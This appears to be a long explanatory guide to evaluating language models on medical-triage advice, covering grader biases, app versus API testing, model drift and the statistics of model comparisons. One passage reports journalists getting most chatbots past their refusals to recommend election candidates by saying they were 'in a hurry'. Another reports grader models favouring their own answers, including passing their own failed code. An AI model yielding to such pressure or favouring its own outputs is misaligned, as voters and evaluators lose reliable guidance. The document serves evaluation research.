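There is good evidence that some models, though not all, favour their own answers when grading. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinicians' questions and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models placed it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was 2.94 places. Hiding the models' names barely changed the results, so the graders were probably responding to style or content. The researchers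 hadn't finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgements, so the study doesn't show whose rankings were more accurate.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by using tasks that a program could check. On coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On HealthBench, it scored its own answers about four points higher than a panel of graders did, after allowing for its general leniency. Criteria about emergency referrals were especially prone to self-preference.

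By contrast, Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in three leading models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude graders favoured answers from their own model families, but Llama and Mistral graders didn't. *AI Evals* says a model can usually grade its own output if it agrees with human labels on a narrow question. That is reasonable for a company improving one product, but riskier when comparing several models. In Afrasyab's study, excluding graders made by the same company as the model being graded changed which model seemed least likely to give overconfident answers. A panel of graders reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. The student should choose a grader from a company that made none of the three models, and measure the grader's error rates separately for each model.

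Evidence about length is also mixed. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons, but only 57% after they made the lengths nearly equal. Some longer summaries may have deserved to win because they included more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested length and content separately by adding filler to some answers and cutting useful content from others. All the graders preferred complete answers to shortened ones, but some also rewarded filler, while Claude penalised it. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders, so a student can't assume a particular grader has this bias.

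Confident wording can also affect a model's grades. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had a Llama model assess job interviews with the same technical content in hedged or confident language. The model rated two of 11 hedged candidates as having at least basic competence, compared with seven of 11 confident ones. The size of the effect depends on the grader's instructions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), more assertive phrasing shifted the probability of a verdict by at most 2 points with one style of prompt and by 8 to 14 points with another. This bias would be harmful in medicine, where "I'm not certain, but please get this checked today" may be the right reply.

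The student can test for both biases with a version of the counterfactual pair. They take 20 replies and make two copies of each, one with harmless filler added and one in a more hesitant tone, leaving the recommendation unchanged. The labels should stay the same. If several change from "today" to "can wait", the grader is responding to the style of the advice, and the student needs to revise the prompt or try another grader before labelling the 1,800 replies.

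## How do you set up a fair comparison of three or more models?

A comparison of models is fair if the differences in their scores come from the models and not from how the evaluator ran them. Before collecting the 1,800 replies, the student has to decide which three models to test, which settings to make identical and which to leave at each company's defaults.

### Choosing the models

Which models to compare depends on the claim being tested. An evaluation needs the most used model if the claim is about the advice most people get, and the most capable model if it is about the best advice available. For a claim about what a hospital or charity could offer through its own service, it needs an open-weight model, which such organisations can adapt and run themselves. The models in the Oxford trial covered a similar range. GPT-4o powered the most popular chatbot, Llama 3 had open weights that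 developers could build medical tools on, and Command R+ was designed to draw on retrieved documents.

In December 2026, the student's first model could be whichever one the free version of ChatGPT gives a new user on the day of the test. The second could be Claude Fable 5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it first among publicly available closed models on 3 December, with a score of 368 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models released at different times. The third could be the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. An organisation that can't use a Chinese model could test Amazon's Ergo instead, the best American open-weight model, which scored 323.

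Raschka also expresses these gaps in days, by finding when a closed model available to the public first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since then. Among earlier open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. The index measures general ability, not whether a model tells people to see a doctor, so a lower score is only weak evidence of worse advice.

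The best open-weight model may also be too large for the people who would want to run it. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives its size as 3 trillion parameters. The memory needed to hold a model is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 3 terabytes, so holding it in memory takes at least 38 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and can run on a powerful desktop computer. If the welfare office wants to know what it could run on its own machines, the student should test a small model like that, even though it is further behind. If the office would pay a hosting firm, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reasonable choice.

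The student names the models in the specification before the main run, because replacing one after reading its replies would make the comparison depend on the results.

### Identical settings or realistic ones?

An evaluator can give every model identical settings, so that differences in the results come from the models themselves. A developer choosing a model to build on needs this comparison. A welfare office that plans to link to a finished product needs a test of each product as users find it, including whatever the company has added to the model.

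Whether to give every model the same search tool depends on whether you are comparing models or apps. A model's training stops well before polling day, so it has to get current information about a race from pages it finds, as Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet*. They traced how five models researched the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok favoured the New York Times while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Giving both the same search tool would help someone compare the models, but could mislead a voter choosing between the two apps. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) gave three older models the same Google search tool because none had built-in search when the study began.

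A model that can search doesn't always do so. When Anthropic tested over 600 prompts about the US midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. An evaluator should therefore record both whether search was available and whether the model searched before each reply.

The student has eight settings to fix or report.

| Setting | How it can distort the comparison | What the student does |
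|---|---|---|
| Version and date | The same name can refer to a different model next month | Uses a dated version if there is one, and saves the time of every reply |
| System prompt | One model may have instructions to be cautious when the others don't | Adds none, and reports any that the company is known to add |
| Web search | One model may have newer information than the others | Makes it available to all three or to none, and records each use |
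| Reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before replying) | One company's "high" may mean far more work than another's | Keeps each default, and reports its name and the average number of tokens used |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | A low temperature makes one model look more consistent | Keeps each default and reports it |
| Reply length | A limit may cut off the recommendation | Sets the limit well above the longest pilot reply and counts any that still reach it |
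| Memory | Earlier chats can influence later replies | Uses a new account with memory off, and a new conversation each time |
| Location | Search results and emergency numbers vary by country | Runs all three from the same country and names it |

Reply length caused trouble for Cen and colleagues, although it looks like the least important of these. To save money, they told models to answer in 100 words or fewer and cut every reply off after 128 tokens. Many replies from the models with search began by summarising the question and ended before answering it. In mid-October, the replies of GPT-4o with search seemed to change suddenly, and the researchers think an increase in unfinished replies could explain this. In the student's evaluation, a short limit would favour a model that opens with "see a doctor today" over one that explains the symptoms first and gives the same advice at the end.

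### The dispute over the midterm tests

People argued publicly in November 2026 about whether to test models through the app or the API. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American nonprofit, had commissioned the study of seven chatbots and AI search tools in which 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. According to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked about every candidate in 63 close races. They had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

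The error rate depended more on the platform than on the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven platforms answered equally many questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average, so few platforms were close to the overall error rate of 13.9%. The platforms also gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

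NPR, the American public radio network, reported these results alongside its own test, which Bot Mutiny summarises. NPR's journalists asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about races in New York, from governor to state assembly. They posed as three voters: a liberal in Brooklyn who cared about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn who cared about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations. At first, all five declined to recommend candidates. The journalists got past most refusals by saying they were "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent, perhaps because wanting a lower cost of living doesn't indicate a preference for either party.

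Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Claude.ai, for example, shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide, when a user asks about registration or polling places. That banner might lead a voter to the right registration deadline if Claude gives a wrong one, such as those it gave for a Michigan district. The system prompt's instructions to be even-handed wouldn't correct such an error. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable.

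Anthropic's objection is sound in principle, and IFPG's comparison is the right kind of answer to it. The strength of that answer depends on how many questions IFPG compared and whether web search was available through both the API and the public website. The objection matters more for the ranking than for the overall finding, because if a study reaches some products through an API and others through their public websites, part of the gap between them may come from the difference in access.

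OpenAI objected to the prompts, saying that NPR's experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair if someone uses NPR's test to estimate how often voters receive lists of candidates. It is weaker against NPR's narrower finding that the refusals gave way under mild pressure, because voters are sometimes in a hurry and can say so without trying to trick the model.

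Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, or about 25 conversations at most. Only 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting at all, so roughly one election conversation in 50 included such a request.

The sample came from late September, when most voters didn't yet have a ballot. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), elections and voting accounted for more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day, about ten times the share in the September sample. People were also much more likely to ask for help choosing in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. To get representative prompts, an evaluator should therefore collect them close to the election and include minor races.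 Even in a representative sample, the fact that a request is rare doesn't show that models answer it well.

### How much does the route matter?

*AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece about an earlier test of five models, reported that experts rated half of the answers to voters' questions inaccurate. It also acknowledged that the developer interfaces used in the test don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

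According to *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), it is largely unknown how much a model's answers to health questions differ between the API and the app. Researchers can choose API settings that resemble the app's, but they can't reproduce the app fully because companies don't document everything they add. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) finds that scores from either the API or the app are an unreliable guide to scores from the other. It also cites earlier work in which identical prompts got different replies from bare API calls and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the chatbots had adapted to their users.

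*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to seven models through both the app and the API, and the models showed less hostility through the API. Answering a questionnaire is very different from giving medical advice, so this result doesn't show which route gives safer replies. It does suggest that the student should measure the difference instead of assuming that the app is more careful.

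The student can start with a small check, pasting one wording of each of the 40 scenarios into each of the three apps (120 messages) and labeling the replies with the usual rules. Suppose that 15% of the app replies get a different label from the matching API reply, while two API replies to the same prompt get different labels 6% of the time (both figures are invented). The extra nine points suggest that using the app instead of the API changes the advice. If most of the extra differences come from one model, a ranking based on the API may not hold for the apps.

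The student can then either limit the claim to the API, which would be of little use to an office that plans to link to an app, or collect all 1,800 replies by hand, which would take 30 hours at a minute each. Collecting them by hand is tedious but possible, and probably worth the time for this decision.

### When a model changes during the test

If the student tests Model A in one week and Model B two weeks later, an update in between could change the result. Companies update their models many times a year, often without announcing it, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that a model can change while its name stays the same.

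Cen and colleagues tracked such changes through the 2024 US presidential election. They wrote 573 questions about candidates, issues, voting and likely results, and asked each in 22 ways, for example by adding "I am a Democrat" at the start or a request for a short answer at the end. With 32 unrelated questions from standard tests, this made 12,638 prompts. They put most of these to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November, which cost $33,482 plus $11,300 in free credits from two of the companies. They also wanted to test the chatbot apps, but message limits prevented this, and they would have needed new accounts every day to keep earlier chats from affecting the replies.

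To detect changes, they converted each reply into an embedding and measured how far it was from the average embedding of that model's replies to the same prompt. If **u** is the embedding of one day's reply and **v** the average over all days, the distance is

d = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A lasting jump in *d* across many questions suggests that something about the model or the test has changed.

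The researchers found three such jumps in models without web access. The jump on 2 October occurred because they had requested "gpt-4o" without a date, and OpenAI switched that name from its May version to its August version. They found no clear cause for the jumps on 3 and 24 September.

The September 3 jump is odd because it appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once. Two rival companies probably didn't change their models on the same day, and the researchers were using a date-stamped version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that should have stayed the same. A change in the researchers' own software could have affected both companies' models, and they switched to a new version of Perplexity's model that same day. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason for evaluators to log every change to their own code.

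Most of the changes were also slight. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote by saying that an accurate forecast wasn't possible, and afterwards it began by apologising. Embeddings change with the wording even when the substance stays the same. The student's labels are better suited to advice because they change only if the recommendation does.

Replies also varied from day to day with the temperature set to 0, which should make a model choose the most probable token every time. Gemini 1.0 Pro's replies varied more than Claude 3 Haiku's. Cen and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. One possibility is that a provider's computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling, and this can change the model's choice between two almost equally probable tokens. Repeats are therefore still needed at temperature 0.

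All 12 models came out before July 2024 and are now old, so the study is more useful for its method than for its findings about particular models. The student can borrow from it by sending each prompt to all three models on the same day and spreading the three repeats over three days, with 600 replies a day. A change in one model would then show up as a difference between its repeats. The student should also send 20 extra prompts to every model each day, and again a week later, to see whether the labels have shifted since the main run.

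### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model avoids silent updates if the evaluator keeps the file. The evaluator can also publish the file's *checksum*, a short code computed from its contents that changes if any part of the file does. Anyone who downloads the model later can then confirm they have the same one. But three mistakes can still make the model perform differently from the one its developer released.

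The first is to use compressed weights without saying so. To fit a model into less memory, people often store each parameter with fewer bits. Suppose a group of parameters lies between −1 and 1. Four bits allow only 16 values, about 0.13 apart, so rounding can move a parameter by up to 0.07. Many of these errors cancel out, but some may tip a close decision. Suppose the next word will be either "today" or "tomorrow", and that the raw score for "today" is higher by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks "today" 52.5% of the time. If compression changes the scores so that "tomorrow" leads by 0.1, "today" falls to 47.5%. That is a small change, but at a temperature of 0 the model would switch from always choosing "today" to always choosing "tomorrow". (These scores are invented.)

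The second mistake is to use the wrong chat format. Developers train a chat model on conversations in which special markers separate the system prompt, the user's message and the reply. Each family of models has its own markers. If the student's software uses another family's markers, or none, the model may continue the patient's message instead of answering it, or give a reply that is fluent but worse than usual. The second problem is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. The student can check for this mistake by printing the exact text that the software sends for one prompt and comparing it with the developer's published format.

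Hosting firms are the third source of trouble. Two firms can offer the same open-weight model under the same name but with different compression, default settings or limits on reply length. Some services pass each request to whichever host is cheapest or least busy, so one set of replies could come from several setups. A firm can also change a model's setup at any time. The student should choose one host, ask what number format it uses and record its name with every reply.

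The student can measure all three effects with the method used to compare the app and the API. They send the same 40 prompts to the original and compressed weights, or to two hosts, and count how much more often the label changes than it does between repeats on the same setup. If the full model is too large to run, the developer's own API is usually the best reference. The student should report urgent scenarios separately, because even if the advice rarely changes overall, a few urgent patients could no longer be told to seek care today.

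Even with the same file, format and software, different types of chip can round numbers differently, so someone who reruns the test should expect similar error rates but not identical replies. The student should therefore publish the replies along with the settings, as Cen and colleagues did. Other researchers can then regrade the replies under a different rule, including those from closed models that the companies have since withdrawn.

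## When is a difference between models real?

A difference between two models is real if it would persist on new prompts of the same kind. Suppose the student sends the 100 urgent prompts once to each of two models. Model A under-triages on 8 of them and Model B on 14. (All results for the student's models in this section are invented.) Model B might have looked safer on another 100 urgent prompts.

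Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The *standard error* of a score is the typical amount by which it would vary from one such sample to the next. For a failure rate *p* on *n* independent prompts it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 2.7 points for Model A and 3.5 for Model B. If the models had answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the 6-point gap would be √(2.7² + 3.5²), or about 4.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and a sound method of calculating it captures the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations. Here it runs from −2.6 to 14.6 points, so Model B could even be slightly better.

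Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Both models answered the same prompts, so the student can do better than treat them as separate samples.

| | Model B under-triages | Model B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A under-triages | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Model A doesn't | 8 | 84 | 92 |
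| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The whole gap comes from the ten prompts on which only one model failed. The student scores each prompt 1 if only Model B failed, −1 if only Model A failed and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.06, and its standard error is

SE = √((share of prompts on which the models differ − gap²)/n) = √((0.10 − 0.06²)/100)

or about 3.1 points. Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Miller calls the improvement "free", since it needs no extra prompts.

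The interval now runs from −0.1 to 12.1 points and only just includes zero. But ten prompts are too few for this formula, which assumes that the average follows a bell curve. An exact test avoids that assumption. If the models were equally good, each of the ten prompts would be like a coin toss deciding which model failed. The two-sided *p-value* is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, which is 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or about 0.11. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so the student hasn't established that Model A is safer. The bell-curve formula gives 0.053, about half the exact figure.

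Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this problem on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, supposed 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. Such intervals can also be absurd. For a model that fails 2 prompts in 100, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and for a model that fails none it has no width at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

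( p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n)

with *z* = 1.96. For 2 failures in 100 it runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

A p-value of 0.11 doesn't show that the models are equally safe either, since the data are compatible with a gap of 12 points. To claim that the models are equivalent, the student would have to choose a margin beforehand, such as 3 points, and find that the whole interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its equivalence bounds in advance.

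### Twenty patients in five wordings

The calculation so far treats the 100 prompts as independent, but they describe only 20 patients, each in five wordings. A model that misjudges the sore calf in the terse message will probably misjudge it in the rambling one too.

Suppose the eight prompts that only Model B failed were all five wordings of one scenario and three of another, and the two that only Model A failed came from a third. The gap then depends on three patients. Miller's formula for grouped questions allows for this by adding up the differences within each scenario before squaring them:

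SE = √( Σ<sub>c</sub> (d<sub>c</sub> − d̄)² ) / n

where *d<sub>c</sub>* is the total for scenario *c* and *d̄* is the average total. The standard error is 6.0 points. If the ten prompts had come from ten different scenarios, it would have been 2.9.

To plan an evaluation, it is easier to summarise this grouping in one number. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients*, written for medical trials, gives the definition: the correlation *ρ* is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. If *ρ* is 0, two wordings of one scenario are no more alike than two unrelated prompts. If it is 1, a model that fails one wording fails all five. With *m* wordings per scenario, *n* prompts carry as much information as

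n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, the student's 100 prompts are worth 100/3, or about 33. If the differences between the models are correlated to the same degree, the standard error of the gap grows by √3, from 3.1 to 5.4 points, and the interval runs from about −5 to 17.

| Design | Prompts | Equivalent independent prompts if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, 5 wordings | 100 | 33 |
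| 20 scenarios, 10 wordings | 200 | 36 |
| 40 scenarios, 5 wordings | 200 | 67 |
| 100 scenarios, 1 wording | 100 | 100 |

Doubling the number of wordings adds the equivalent of three independent prompts, while doubling the number of scenarios doubles the information. At this correlation, 20 scenarios can't give more information than 40 independent prompts, however many wordings the student writes. The wordings are still useful for checking whether style changes the advice.

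*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the same design on real results. When 100 maths problems came from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When the problems were five variants each of 20 templates, the standard deviation was 6.6 points, and ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the grouping, contained the true score only 69% of the time. Results on variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so using ten variants per template instead of five would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

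Grouping doesn't always matter this much. On a coding test whose tasks come from 12 software projects, Qiu found that the typical correlation within a project was only about 0.03. The student's figure of 0.5 is therefore a guess until there are results to estimate the correlation from. If it were 0.2, the 100 prompts would be worth 56 independent ones, and if it were 0.8, only 24.

The simplest sound analysis is to average each model's answers about each patient and compare the 20 pairs of averages. Alternatively, the student can resample whole scenarios, much as *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions. A program draws 20 scenarios at random, allowing duplicates, recalculates the gap and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps form the interval. This method needs a reasonable number of scenarios. In Qiu's test, such intervals contained the true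 score 93% of the time with 20 templates but only 85% with ten.

### What repeats measure

The student's full design asks each prompt three times, but the resulting 300 answers still concern the same 20 patients, so they shouldn't be counted as 300 independent prompts. If the two models failed at the same rates over all three rounds, counting them that way would divide the paired standard error by √3, giving 1.8 points, and would wrongly make a 6-point gap look conclusive.

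Miller separates two sources of variation. Prompts differ in difficulty, and a model's answers to one prompt differ by chance. With *K* answers to each of *n* independent prompts, the variance of the average score is

(variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

so repeats reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, three repeats cut the total variance by 44%. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

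Averaging repeated answers to each question can still help a lot, especially in a paired comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on maths and coding tests and found that chance variation in the answers usually exceeded the variation between questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, a difference between two models had to reach 11 points to be significant with one answer per question and no pairing. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers as well lowered it to between 2 and 4. However, Wang's data come from tests with right answers, and the analysis doesn't adjust for related questions. Repeats also don't reduce the noise if a model gives a patient the same advice every time.

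Whether repeats are enough also depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. With enough repeats, the student could learn almost exactly how the models treat these 20 patients, but repeats alone won't show how the models would treat the next 20, which is what the welfare office needs to know.

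Repeats are the only way to measure how consistent a model is. One model might under-triage the same two of the 20 patients every time, while another under-triages each patient one time in ten. Both have an under-triage rate of 10%, but only the second gives different advice to people with the same symptoms.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get rid of chance variation, unless people will use the model at that temperature. At temperature 0, a prompt that gets good advice 60% of the time might always get it, and one that gets it 40% of the time might never get it. In a simple true-or-false example, Miller shows that setting the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions, which repeating the questions can't reduce.

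### When a model never fails

Suppose a third model under-triages on none of 100 independent prompts. Its true rate could still be about 3%. If the rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts would be (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Doctors call this the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of treatments, recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless.

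Drug researchers use the rule of three to work out how high a rate of harm a study of a given size could exclude. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* judged it feasible to include 1,250 patients given the painkiller within two years. It calculated that seeing no liver problems in that many patients would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a model gives dangerous advice less than once in 1,000 urgent cases, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure.

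The student's prompts aren't independent, which weakens the bound considerably. At a correlation of 0.5, a model with no failures on the 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 9%. The student can't estimate the correlation if the model never fails, so it is safer to count only the 20 patients, which raises the bound to about 14%. A grader that misses one failure in ten would raise each of these bounds by about a tenth.

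*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups, where the limits are even wider. If a model answers ten independent prompts about chest pain without a failure, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be 26%.

### Three or more models

Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests, and each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. They aren't independent, because they share models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found a rate of about 19% in simulations. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, reduced the rate to about 4%.

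The Holm correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. Suppose the p-values are 0.01 for A against C, 0.04 for B against C and 0.11 for A against B. The student compares the smallest with 0.05/3 (about 0.017), the next with 0.05/2 (0.025) and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first that misses its threshold. Here 0.01 passes but 0.04 doesn't, so only the difference between A and C counts as significant.

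Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which differences between models count as significant. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open-weight models on 1,497 shared exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards. One of those three just missed the threshold under another defensible method, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes recommends first running a single test for any difference among the models and comparing pairs only if it finds one.

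The student's main claim is an exception and needs no correction. To claim that Model A is better than both other models, the student needs it to pass a test against each. If Model A is really no better than Model B, the student can make the false claim only if the test against Model B gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. A correction would be necessary if the student had waited for the results and then claimed that whichever model came first was the safest.

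### Rankings that depend on the weights

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models, as it did with mild and severe errors. Suppose that Model A makes 8 under-triage errors and Model B makes 14, and that, per 100 non-urgent prompts, Model A over-triages on 30 and Model B on 12. If an under-triage error counts *w* times as much as an over-triage error, Model A's total is 8*w* + 30 and Model B's is 14*w* + 12, so Model A is better if *w* is above 3. The combined score also has some uncertainty.

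With the student's weight of 10, the totals are 110 and 152, but the weight also multiplies the uncertainty about under-triage. If both gaps have a standard error of 5.4 points and vary independently, the standard error of Model A's 42-point lead is about 54. The lead never exceeds 1.1 standard errors, however large *w* becomes. The student can say that Model A over-triages more, but not that it has the better total.

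*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* charts how a comparison changes across many weightings, accounting for standard errors. In its example, one model dominated certain types of task despite a poor overall result. The student has only two rates to combine, so a line chart of the gap and its interval for weights from 1 to 20 would be enough. The student should calculate the interval by resampling each urgent scenario together with its non-urgent partner, since the two share a complaint.

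### How many scenarios to write

The student can do most of this arithmetic before writing any prompts. An evaluation has 80% *power* for a gap if it would detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. A simplified version of Miller's formula for the number of independent prompts is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

where *δ* is the gap to detect and *V* is the variance of the difference between the models on a single prompt. For one answer per prompt, *V* is the share of prompts on which the models differ minus *δ*². The table assumes that Model A alone fails on 2% of prompts and that *ρ* is 0.5.

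| True gap | Independent prompts needed | Scenarios needed with five wordings each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 210 | 126 |
| 10 points | 102 | 61 |
| 20 points | 39 | 24 |

With 20 urgent scenarios, the student could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more. Three repeats would make smaller gaps detectable, but how much smaller depends on how much the answers vary.

The specification requires Model A to lead both other models by at least 10 points. With a standard error of 5.4, Model A would lead an equally good model by that much only about 3% of the time, so the rule protects well against a false claim that it is better. But if Model A's true lead over each of the others is exactly 10 points, it will miss the target at least half the time, so missing the target would be weak evidence that Model A is no better.

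The remedy is to test more patients, with fewer wordings for each. Sixty urgent scenarios in two wordings each make 120 prompts, hardly more than before, but give as much information as 80 independent prompts. The five styles can rotate among the scenarios so that the set still covers them all. The extra work falls mostly on clinicians, because each new patient needs a reference answer, whereas generating another model reply takes almost no work. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network that includes Britain, Japan and the United States, likewise advises evaluators to balance the numbers of items and trials against their budget. It adds that a quirk shared by the items is less likely to affect the results when the items are more varied.

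Evaluators can estimate *ρ* from earlier results. Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources, which would take up most of a small project's budget. A student without a pilot can plan for a range of values, then publish the observed correlation for later evaluators to use.

### Reporting the result

Miller suggests printing the standard error beside each score, together with the number of questions and groups, and giving the paired difference between models its own interval. The student's report on the 100 urgent prompts might include this:

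| 100 prompts from 20 scenarios, ρ = 0.5 | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage rate | 8% | 14% | 6 points |
| Standard error | 4.7 points | 6.0 points | 5.4 points |
| 95% interval | 3% to 22% | 6% to 29% | −5 to 17 points |
| Severe errors | 3 replies, 2 patients | 2 replies, 1 patient | Listed in full |

The intervals for the two models use the Wilson formula with 33 prompts instead of 100. Model A's interval includes the welfare office's 10% limit, so the student can't say whether the model meets that limit. There are too few severe errors to calculate a useful rate, and readers learn more from seeing the messages and replies.

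These intervals cover only chance variation in which patients and replies the student got. They leave out other sources of variation, such as the choice of grader and its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small in tests of safety and political ideology.

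The student should publish the analysis code and a table of the prompts, replies and labels, with one row for each answer. Readers can then pair the models and group the prompts by patient, which they can't do with averages alone. If a scenario has to stay private, the student can publish its labels under a scenario number without the text. A free Python library, *evalci* (2026), calculates paired, grouped and corrected comparisons from such a table, so the student doesn't have to program the formulas.

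## Which step of building an evaluation is hardest?

Defining what to measure is probably the hardest step, because later steps are less likely to expose a mistake in it than a mistake in any other step. Not everyone who builds evaluations would agree. Other plausible candidates are reading outputs to discover how models fail, obtaining reference answers that experts agree on, and showing that scores predict what happens to people.

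### The case for each step

Daniel McKinnon, who worked as a product manager on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, said in 2025 that the hardest part is defining what to measure. The newsletter Product Growth quotes him asking teams who want Llama to do something not to send him a product spec. A spec can ask for "helpful health advice", which each reader can interpret differently. An evaluation has to be more specific, because somebody must decide whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" passes.

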